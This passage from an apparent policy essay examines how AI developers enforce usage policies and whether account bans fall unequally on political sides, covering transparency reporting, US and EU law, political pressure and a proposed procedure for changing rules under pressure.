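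Without counts by rule, the totals are nearly useless for studying political bias. Suppose that 2,000 of the 11.4 million account bans Anthropic issued in the first half of 2026 were for breaking election rules, that all 2,000 fell on side A, and that the remaining bans split evenly between the two sides. Side A would have lost 5,701,000 accounts and side B 5,699,000, a difference of about 0.04%, which is too small to reveal that election enforcement was completely one-sided.

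Anthropic could publish more detail, because it already breaks down its child-safety reports by how the material was detected. Of the 15,079 reports it made in the same period, 12,614 came from matching known images and 2,018 from a classifier that detects new ones.

Publishing the reasons for reversals would be just as useful. A reviewer might restore an account because a classifier misread the text, an earlier reviewer made a mistake, someone had hacked the account, the user supplied new information, or the penalty was too harsh. If classifier errors accounted for most of the 42,000 reversals in early 2026, that would suggest that flagging had become less accurate. If most were for excessive penalties, the rise in reversals would more likely be due to more lenient reviewers.

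European law requires more detailed reporting, but only on part of the service. Anthropic's February 2026 report under the Digital Services Act covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that fall within the law, so readers can't directly compare it with the worldwide totals. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains that companies have had to use a uniform template since July 2025 because their earlier reports were too inconsistent to compare. The template was designed mainly for platforms that host posts, and Anthropic notes that it is "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai. Its category for negative effects on civic discourse or elections could provide a count of election-related actions in Europe, but not a separate count for each political side.

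The most informative breakdown would follow the clauses of each developer's usage policy, because companies mostly enforce their own rules. Agence Europe reported that platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms. OpenAI said it did the same whenever it moderated on its own initiative in 2024. A breakdown by type of illegal content would therefore reveal little.

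The law's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Anthropic calculated that it was well below that number in the six months to October 2025. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the European Commission was considering whether to apply stricter duties to ChatGPT as a search engine. MLex also reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, had complained that ChatGPT did not meet basic reporting expectations.

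OpenAI's threat reports describe individual operations in detail, including what the operators wrote and whom they imitated, which gives outsiders far more to examine than a ban total does. But OpenAI chooses the cases, and most of the 2026 cases concern foreign states. Readers can't use the reports to work out how many domestic accounts OpenAI banned on each political side, how often it was wrong, or what share of such operations it missed.

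Government involvement is another gap in disclosure. OpenAI counted 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but those are different from requests to ban a critic's account or have the model avoid a subject. The Oversight Board says AI companies should disclose and explain how they respond to requests that affect a model's output. It had earlier advised Meta to count requests that cite the company's own rules separately from those that cite national law. Otherwise, an official could report opponents under a company's own rules without those reports ever appearing in the figures for legal demands. Meta showed that part of this is practical in 2024, when it adopted the board's advice to tell users why it removed their content, including when a government had asked for the removal.

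Wan and colleagues' index gives developers little incentive to fill these gaps. They scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, five of which concern usage policies. Anthropic was the only company to earn all five points. OpenAI, xAI and Midjourney each earned three, and Meta earned two. One point is for publishing statistics on enforcement, and Anthropic earned it by publishing totals, without a breakdown by rule or an error rate. The 2025 edition also dropped the indicators on justifying decisions and allowing appeals, so a company could now get full marks for its usage policy without giving banned users any reasons.

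Companies have also become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies its researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic did not submit one, so the researchers compiled its answers from public documents.

Independent appeals could provide evidence about mistakes that doesn't depend on a company's own reviewers. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a certified body that hears disputes about suspended accounts and removed posts. The body covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but no AI service.

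### Whether openness increases trust

Research on social media suggests that specific explanations make moderation seem fairer. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) cites a finding by Gonçalves and colleagues that pointing users to general guidelines made a removal seem less fair, while a clear explanation increased trust. *Who Should Set the Standards?* cites a finding that people who knew a platform's rules, or learned why it had removed their post, were more likely to consider the decision fair. Explanations also helped users follow the rules, and bot-written explanations worked about as well as human-written ones. An AI developer could therefore send specific notices to millions of users without staff writing each one.

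These findings show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size, and losing a post matters less than losing an account. *Who, Why, and How* notes that users who receive an explanation are more likely to keep participating, but that they may have learned to get around the rule instead of accepting it.

Fair procedure seems to help less than a favourable result. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) reports a survey experiment in which each participant saw four moderation decisions, one each attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a jury of users. The researchers had invented the decisions and told participants so only at the end. Participants rated whether each process could be impartial, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether it should have the authority to decide. They rated expert panels higher than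 algorithms or juries, but their ratings depended more on whether they agreed with the decision than on who had made it. This limits what a good process can achieve in a political dispute, because supporters of the side with more bans will probably disagree with more of the decisions.

In the survey of 2,564 people about election denial and other harmful falsehoods, Republicans were less willing than Democrats to remove posts or penalise accounts. So a Republican and a Democrat could read the same clear explanation and still disagree about whether the penalty was fair.

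Disclosure can reduce trust. *Automated Comment Moderation Enhances Social Media Advertising Performance* (2026) tested the effect of a platform telling consumers that a brand's comments were moderated. When the harmful comments were about the brand itself, the disclosure reversed moderation's effect on people's willingness to buy, apparently because they trusted the brand less. It also lowered their trust in the platform. The researchers expected no reversal for comments that anyone would find harmful, since removing those looks less self-interested.

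The experiment concerned advertising, but the same suspicion could arise in politics. OpenAI, which depends on data centres, banned accounts that blamed them for higher electricity bills. It had good grounds, because the accounts probably belonged to a covert Chinese operation, but people who share the complaint might trust the company less after reading about the ban. Keeping the ban quiet would be riskier, since it would look worse if it leaked. OpenAI could make its explanation more credible by having another company or an outside researcher confirm that the accounts were deceptive.

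A developer could test the effect of explanations on its own users. It could randomly send some banned users a specific notice and others its current one, then invite them to a voluntary survey about their politics and whether the ban was fair. If 20% of those who get the current notice consider the ban fair, detecting a rise to 25% with 80% power would take about 1,090 responses for each notice on each political side, or about 4,400 in total. Detecting a five-point difference between the effects on the two sides would take roughly twice as many. With millions of bans every half-year, the developer could collect that many responses even if very few people answered. It could also compare how often users in the two notice groups broke rules after winning their accounts back, which would help to show whether users learn from explanations to follow the rules or to evade them.

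### Publishing sanctions by political side

The strongest reason to publish a political breakdown is that people can check it. Researchers could compare the figures with their own tests, and supporters of either party could see whether a gap had grown since the previous year. Publishing on a fixed schedule would also make it harder for the developer to stay silent when the results got worse.

Publication also protects the developer against leaks. Someone inside the company is likely to know the ratio, and a leaked spreadsheet would probably contain only the number of bans on each side. By the time the developer had explained that violation rates differed, many people would have concluded that it had hidden the figures because they were damning. If it publishes first, it can present the ratio with the evidence needed to interpret it.

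But a published ratio could become a quota. A manager who knows the figures come out in June could delay correct bans on side A in May, or have investigators search harder for violators on side B. Hiding running totals from the people who decide cases would reduce the temptation, but senior managers would still know what result they wanted. An auditor could look for sudden changes in either side's detection rate shortly before each publication.

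Many readers will see only the ratio, however carefully the developer explains it. Opponents of the party with more violations could use the figures to call all its supporters cheats, although only a tiny fraction of them were sanctioned. A government that disliked the result could retaliate against the developer. In a country that persecutes its opposition, officials might treat the figures as a reason to investigate opposition supporters who use AI. The developer should give the breakdown for such a country only to an auditor outside it, or not produce it at all.

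There is also a privacy objection. Under the Santa Clara Principles, companies should report hate speech enforcement by targeted group where the group is apparent, but should not collect data about targeted groups for that purpose. The same restraint would rule out building political profiles of users to fill in a table. Temporary labels on content would fit it better. A survey, even a voluntary one, would need a separate justification because it collects new data.

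The case for publication is convincing when the developer can estimate violation rates and errors reasonably well, an outsider has checked the estimates, and publishing them poses little danger to users. If the developer can't meet those conditions, it could still publish its counts by rule and the results of its paired tests, and leave the ratio of sanctions to the auditor. The public would have less to check, but the developer would avoid publishing a number nobody could interpret.

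### A sample table

The figures below are invented. They cover one country for one year, with an estimated two million accounts on each side. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals for violation rates estimated from a random sample of accounts. Precision comes from a new review of past sanctions.

| Rule | Accounts sanctioned (A / B) | Estimated violation rate (A / B) | Precision (A / B) | Reversals per 100 appeals (A / B) |
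|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks of fake personas | 2,000 / 800 | 0.12% (0.10–0.14) / 0.04% (0.03–0.05) | 90% / 75% | 20 / 35 |
| False voting instructions | 400 / 250 | 0.020% (0.013–0.027) / 0.020% (0.013–0.027) | 80% / 80% | Suppressed |
| Fabricated recordings of candidates | Suppressed | Suppressed | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The sanctions in the first two rows total 2,400 on side A and 1,050 on side B, a ratio of about 2.3. The two rules need different explanations, but a reader who saw only that ratio could infer one overall pattern.

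For fake personas, side A had 2,400 violators and side B had 800. Multiplying sanctions by precision gives 1,800 correct sanctions on side A and 600 on side B, so the developer caught 75% of violators on each side. It also sanctioned 200 innocent users on each side. Side B's precision was lower and its reversal rate higher because violations were rarer there. These differences could look like bias, so the developer should explain them directly beneath the table, where a journalist copying the figures will see the explanation.

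The row on voting instructions is more worrying. The estimated violation rates are equal, but the developer caught 320 of about 400 violators on side A and 200 of about 400 on side B. The estimates are uncertain enough that, at the extremes of their ranges, side A's violation rate would be about twice side B's, which would more than explain the difference in how many were caught. The developer should examine a larger sample before it concludes that detection is biased. It could also hold this row back for a fixed period while it looks for the violations it missed, because operators could otherwise learn from the figures that posing as side B's supporters is safer.

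The table omits any figure based on fewer than 20 accounts. It also omits the overall total, since readers could use it to work out the missing counts. The developer should list accounts run from abroad and accounts whose political side it couldn't determine on separate lines. If the undetermined accounts outnumber those on either side, readers will know not to put much weight on the ratio between the two sides.

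## Law and political pressure to change the results

When one political side visibly loses more accounts, its politicians are likely to demand a change. American law mostly leaves an AI developer free to refuse or comply. European law regulates how some services explain and review their sanctions, but it doesn't require equal numbers of sanctions for each party. In both places, the developer must decide for itself whether a complaint justifies changing a rule.

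### The Texas and Florida laws

Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 to stop large social networks from suppressing conservative opinions. The Texas law barred platforms with at least 50 million monthly users from moderating posts by viewpoint and required them to hear appeals, according to *Moody v. NetChoice*, an account of the litigation by the free-speech group FIRE. Florida prohibited platforms from banning political candidates and required them to apply their standards consistently. The trade associations NetChoice and CCIA sued both states.

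The Supreme Court decided the two cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024. It held that a platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show in its main feed, so the First Amendment protects those choices. CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Online Speech* quotes Justice Elena Kagan's conclusion that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". A law that ordered Facebook to remove equal numbers of posts by Democrats and Republicans would be hard to defend after that ruling.

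The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without striking down either law. The associations had challenged the laws as a whole, which requires judges to weigh a law's unconstitutional uses against its legitimate ones, and the lower courts had not done that. Sieff, Kumar and Gossett (2024) explained in *Moody Decision Confirms First Amendment Protects Online Platforms* that the orders blocking enforcement stayed in place in the meantime. The Court also left open how the First Amendment applies to direct messages and to feeds that respond only to what users click on. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it leaves moderation to an AI tool. AI developers use such tools constantly, although their staff write the policies the tools apply.

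*Moody* fits AI developers imperfectly. A developer that trains its model to decline a request for a campaign speech is deciding what its own product will write, which resembles the choices the Court protected. Closing an account used for private drafting is more like turning away a customer, which the Court did not consider. The Texas law covers services whose main purpose is for users to post things to one another, so it probably excludes chatbots. Florida's definition covers any information service with more than $100 million in annual revenue, and the federal court there has held that it extends beyond what people ordinarily call social media, so it might include a large chatbot.

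Florida's consistency requirement is the closest American law has come to a general duty of equal enforcement. In his *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Robert Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida considered it probably too vague to be constitutional. A platform makes millions of decisions and could face severe penalties if a jury later found one inconsistent with another. The same law demands favourable treatment for candidates and journalistic organisations, so platforms would have to be consistent and make exceptions at the same time. A legislature could write a clearer duty by specifying a test, such as a maximum difference in error rates, but Florida's law specifies none.

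Hinkle denied both sides' requests for a ruling without a trial. *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judge would hear the case without a jury in September, and NetChoice still lists it as in progress. Most of the disputed provisions remain blocked. The exceptions include duties to publish moderation standards and to tell users when they change, which an appeals court considered likely constitutional. The Texas case is also unfinished. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*, an appeals court returned it to the trial judge in November 2024 to establish how platforms' algorithms, automated tools and human reviewers work.

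### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" in February 2025. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked for submissions from people whom platforms had banned, demonetised or made less visible, according to FIRE's *The FTC is overstepping its authority*. MediaPost's *FTC Investigates 'Censorship' By Social Platforms* reported that the FTC suggested decisions to "cut users off" might raise antitrust concerns. Ferguson said the agency isn't "the censorship police" but could treat censorship by dominant companies as an abuse of market power (Casper, 2025).

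According to the magazine Reason, discrimination against conservatives would not in itself be illegal, even if it happened. The FTC would need some other violation, such as collusion, or deception if a developer promised to treat all parties alike and secretly did not. In 2026 the FTC settled with advertising agencies, which Ferguson accused of conspiring to disadvantage certain ideas, according to a report on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026). AI developers that warn one another about influence operations would be legally safer if each one reviewed the evidence and decided for itself, which would also stop one company's mistake from spreading to the rest.

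The inquiry stopped taking public comments in May 2025 and appears not to have produced a case against any company for banning users on one political side. In a related investigation, a judge temporarily blocked the FTC in August 2025 from demanding records from Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025).

### Pressure over what models say

The Trump administration has used its power as a customer to influence AI models' answers. The White House's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models bought by federal agencies to be "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't correct the problem may have to pay the costs of ending the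 contract.

The order is in force. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put the principles into new contracts (*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2025). Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. The Department of Energy issued its own instructions in May. The requirements don't apply to national security systems (Axios, *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*, 2025).

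The order concerns what a model produces, which could include refusals if the model declines one party's requests and accepts the other's. It doesn't tell a developer whom to ban from its public service. A developer can meet the terms in the version it sells to agencies without changing its usage policy. Informal pressure is the harder problem. A company with large federal contracts may worry that officials will hold an unpopular ban against it, even though no contract mentions bans.

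State officials have applied pressure too. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had allegedly placed Donald Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested the answers might break consumer protection law and demanded documents about how the companies suppressed or down-ranked information. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* quotes legal scholars who considered his legal theory baseless. The letters concerned chatbot answers and did not mention bans, but a demand that broad could turn up records about enforcement. The letters appear not to have led to a lawsuit, and Bailey left office that September to join the FBI.

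The main legal protection against such threats comes from *NRA v. Vullo*, a unanimous 2024 Supreme Court decision. A New York regulator had allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The Court held that officials may not use their powers to coerce private companies into punishing speech that the government could not punish itself. Officials can still criticise a company or try to persuade it. It is hard to tell persuasion from a threat, particularly when the official also regulates the company or buys from it.

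A developer may therefore reject a politician's complaint about a gap, but it can't ignore a valid subpoena or court order, and would have to challenge one it considered unlawful. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Platformer that the formal rule doesn't matter much if companies have political reasons to appease officials. A politician can also benefit from demanding documents without a lawsuit, because embarrassing messages between employees are useful however a court would have ruled.

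### Pressure from Democratic officials

Officials in the Biden administration pressed social networks to remove posts about COVID-19 and vaccines. Missouri and Louisiana sued, but in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled that they and the other plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown that the government's requests caused the harm they complained of. The platforms had begun restricting such posts before many of the requests and often used their own judgement. Because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the Court did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully.

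Two months later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to Congress that senior officials had repeatedly pressured Meta for months over COVID-19 content, including humour and satire, and had expressed frustration when it disagreed. He called the pressure wrong but accepted that Meta had made the decisions to remove posts itself.

On his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order promising to end such interference. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The New Jawboning* (2026) argues that the administration has since redirected the pressure through the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission. In March 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies for records of any attempt by the Biden administration to make them censor lawful speech in AI products.

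Some official requests are well founded. In August 2024 five secretaries of state, four of them Democrats, wrote to Elon Musk because the chatbot Grok had wrongly told people that ballot deadlines had passed in several states. Anyone could check that claim against the states' deadlines. Grok then began directing election questions to an official voting website. The correction helped voters of every party, whatever the secretaries' motives. There was no comparable record for checking Bailey's complaint about the ranking of presidents.

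### What European law requires

Several duties in the EU's Digital Services Act would help a user who suspected political bias. Under Article 14, a service must explain its restrictions in its terms, including how it uses algorithms and human reviewers. It must apply those restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' freedom of expression. A company that quietly spared one party's supporters to avoid a dispute with that party's government would have trouble calling its enforcement objective. But Article 14 doesn't require equal numbers of sanctions on each side, so unequal numbers alone wouldn't violate it.

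Article 17 requires services that store users' content to explain their reasons when they remove content or suspend an account over it. The notice must state the facts, the rule, whether automation was used, and how to contest the decision. Under Article 20, online platforms must give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, and can't let software alone decide the outcome. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent certified body, although the company doesn't have to accept its decision. Small companies are exempt from some of these duties.

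How much of this applies to an AI model depends on what the service does. The Act covers intermediaries, which carry, store or publish information supplied by users. A prompt saved in someone's chat history may count as stored information, but the model's answer did not come from the user. Only services that spread users' content to the public, such as a gallery of shared chatbots, must offer appeals. A person banned for private drafts might therefore have a right under the Act to be told why, but not to appeal. Anthropic treats only parts of Claude.ai as covered. The largest services must also assess their effects on elections and pay for independent audits.

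American and European demands can conflict. In August 2025, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson warned several American technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy foreign rules might violate US consumer protection law. If one country's law requires a change, a developer can reduce the risk by applying the change only to users there and telling them why.

### How Facebook and Meta responded to charges of bias

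Facebook's handling of misinformation penalties shows how political pressure can lead to unequal treatment. In 2020, a page that received two strikes for false posts within 90 days became a "repeat offender", which reduced its reach and could stop it from advertising. That August, NBC News reported from leaked internal documents that employees had deleted strikes against some conservative pages, including those of Breitbart and the commentators Diamond and Silk, with oversight from the company's leadership. The documents suggested that employees were worried about accusations of bias against conservatives. BuzzFeed News gave a similar account and reported that Facebook had fired an employee who collected evidence of such preferential treatment.

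Facebook replied that outside fact-checkers rated the posts but the company decided whether repeated violations deserved further penalties. Its use of this discretion was a problem because a page's chances of leniency seemed to depend partly on how much trouble its owner could cause. The discretion itself wasn't improper, since fact-checkers make mistakes and some strikes may have deserved deletion.

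Suppose two strikes bring a penalty, and 60 pages on side A and 20 on side B have two strikes each. If managers delete one strike from 40 of side A's pages, every side B page that had two strikes is still penalised, compared with one in three on side A. The result looks fair because each side has 20 penalised pages.

A company can also adjust a change that applies to everyone so that it suits one side. In October 2020 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Facebook had worried in 2017 about how a planned reduction in political news would affect right-wing sites. Engineers redesigned the change, and left-leaning sites such as *Mother Jones* lost more traffic than they would have under the original plan. Facebook denied that it had meant to affect particular publishers.

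In January 2025 Meta announced it would replace its American fact-checkers with Community Notes. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Meta also dropped some restrictions on discussing immigration and gender, and began relying on user reports, rather than automated systems, to find less serious violations. Meta's American fact-checking program ended that April. Community Notes carried no penalties, so the change eliminated any political gap in fact-checking penalties without showing whether the earlier penalties had been fair.

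Meta estimated that mistakes in its American enforcement fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share of Facebook views that went to bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. A company that takes fewer actions will usually make fewer mistakes, and these figures don't show how many violations Meta missed. Meta also did not break the figures down by political side, so the effect on political fairness is unknown. On X, notes about elections were less likely than others to get the agreement they needed, which suggests the new system will be weakest in the disputes that led Meta to adopt it.

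Platformer attributes Meta's change, and YouTube's decision to stop removing false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election, to pressure from conservatives. The order of events fits that explanation, but the companies may have had other motives, including cost and their owners' opinions. Concessions did little to end the complaints. Senator Hawley, for instance, had dismissed the review that Facebook commissioned from Jon Kyl.

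### How a neutral rule can change who posts

A party may notice that its supporters post less after a platform tightens its rules and complain that moderators are suppressing them. In Bao and Liu's 2025 model, introduced earlier, supporters can post less even when moderators remove only toxic posts and ignore the politics of what they review.

The result depends on the reactions that civil authors expect. Suppose authors care as much about a hostile reaction as about a friendly one. In the model, a reader on the author's own side approves of a civil post 50% of the time and reacts with hostility 25% of the time, for an average score of 1/4. For a reader on the other side the average is 1/4 − α, where α again measures how much people dislike their opponents relative to toxicity. Across the whole audience:

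expected reaction = 1/4 − (α × opponents' share of the audience)

If α is 0.5 and the groups make up 60% and 40% of users, civil authors in the larger group expect 0.05 and those in the smaller group expect −0.05. Removing toxic posts leaves more attention for the remaining ones, which magnifies both numbers, so the larger group writes more and the smaller group writes less. If α is below about 0.42, both groups write more after moderation, and if it is above 0.625, both write less.

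Several assumptions produce this result:

- Each user is permanently toxic or civil, so a sanction never teaches anyone to behave better.
- Moderators never remove a civil post by mistake.
- Every post that survives is equally likely to reach readers on either side.
- Everyone belongs to one of the two groups.

Bao and Liu also consider readers who have no political side and care only about toxicity. If at least a sixth of users in the example above are neutral, moderation no longer discourages either group. If authors care half as much about hostile reactions as about friendly ones, the smaller group withdraws only when α exceeds 0.83. Showing posts mainly to the author's own side can protect civil authors in the smaller group, but it may also encourage toxic ones.

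Bao and Liu did not fit the model to data on real users, though they mention two cases in which a policy change had wider effects. After Reddit banned several toxic communities in 2020, some former members became more active, but most posted less or stopped, especially the less toxic members. After Twitter relaxed its rules in 2022, hate speech nearly doubled. Neither case tests the model's predictions about political minorities. The model gives a company under pressure a reason to investigate a party's silence, but not to treat it as proof of bias.

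### A procedure for changing a rule under pressure

A developer needs a way to accept good complaints from powerful people without rewarding their power. The cases above suggest five steps.

1. **Log the request.** Staff should record who asked for a change, what they wanted, and any threat or offer that came with it. The log should include phone calls and private meetings, and requests from every party. Facebook's deleted strikes became public only through a leak, while a log that an outside auditor can read makes private favours harder to hide.
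2. **Require evidence of error or harm.** A ratio between the two sides is a reason to run tests, not a reason to change the rule. Complainants can't see the developer's data, so one specific and plausible example should be enough to make the developer investigate. The people who run the tests shouldn't know who complained.
3. **Apply the change to all sides.** If the developer relaxes a rule for one party's supporters, it should do the same for their opponents, and reopen every past sanction that the change affects. Before deciding, it should estimate the effect on each side and ask whether it would accept the same change if the other party had requested it.
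4. **Publish the reason.** The explanation should mention that a government or party asked for the change, and describe the evidence. If the developer would be embarrassed to publish the real reason, it probably shouldn't make the change.
5. **Avoid changes close to an election.** A developer could freeze its political rules in a country for 90 days before a national vote there. A worldwide freeze would hardly ever end, because some country is nearly always about to vote. Anthropic achieved much the same by bringing in its 2026 policy just after the American midterms.

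The freeze needs two exceptions. The developer must still correct mistakes during the freeze, because otherwise wrongly banned people would lose their accounts for the whole campaign. It may also need an emergency rule against a new and serious form of deception. That rule should apply to everyone and expire soon after the vote unless the developer adopts it through the normal process.

A developer can't delay complying with court orders and binding laws until it has run its own tests, so it has to handle them separately. It should still log them, limit their effect to the country concerned, and publish them where the law allows.

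### Two complaints

In the first hypothetical case, the chair of party A complains five weeks before an election that the developer has banned volunteers for translating leaflets, and supplies three examples. Testers then submit matched translation jobs for both parties and find that the classifier treats the parties alike, so a paired test alone would have missed the problem. The classifier flags 9% of lawful translation jobs but only 0.1% of other lawful campaign work, because it mistakes one leaflet translated into eight languages for messages from eight invented speakers. The error affects party A more because its volunteers translate more.

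This complaint is justified, even though the classifier's errors are not politically motivated. The developer corrects the classifier immediately, under the exception for mistakes, and reviews all 400 bans that relied on the flag, 300 on side A and 100 on side B. New reviewers find that 240 people on side A and 80 on side B did nothing wrong, and the developer restores their accounts. If it had originally banned 900 accounts on side A and 400 on side B, the totals fall to 660 and 320, and the ratio of side A bans to side B bans falls only from 2.25 to about 2.1. This complaint gives the developer no reason to reduce the ratio further, and the developer should say so when it publishes the correction.

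In the second case, a government minister from party A points out that the developer has banned 600 of the party's supporters for running networks of fake personas, and only 200 supporters of party B. The minister wants the developer to permit networks of up to 20 personas, and hints that it might lose a public contract if it refuses. Staff log the hint and tell the company's lawyers, who can consider whether it amounts to coercion. Testers who know nothing about the minister examine a sample of bans from each side and find that about 95% were correct on each. They also plant invented networks for each side, and the system catches 80% of each set.

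The review of the complaint found a difference in conduct but no error, so the developer should leave the rule alone. The proposed change would not remove the gap. If half of the banned accounts on each side belonged to networks of 20 personas or fewer, the change would reduce the bans to 300 and 100, still three to one, and could let hundreds of deceptive accounts return. The developer should publish the test results and its reason for refusing. About 5% of the bans on each side were wrong. Those account owners can still appeal, and the developer should restore the accounts its testers found.

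The minister might have a better argument about the choice of rules. If party B's campaign pays influencers to hide its sponsorship and the usage policy doesn't cover that, the minister could ask the developer to prohibit it. That request deserves a proper review after the election, and the threat about the contract shouldn't count for or against it.
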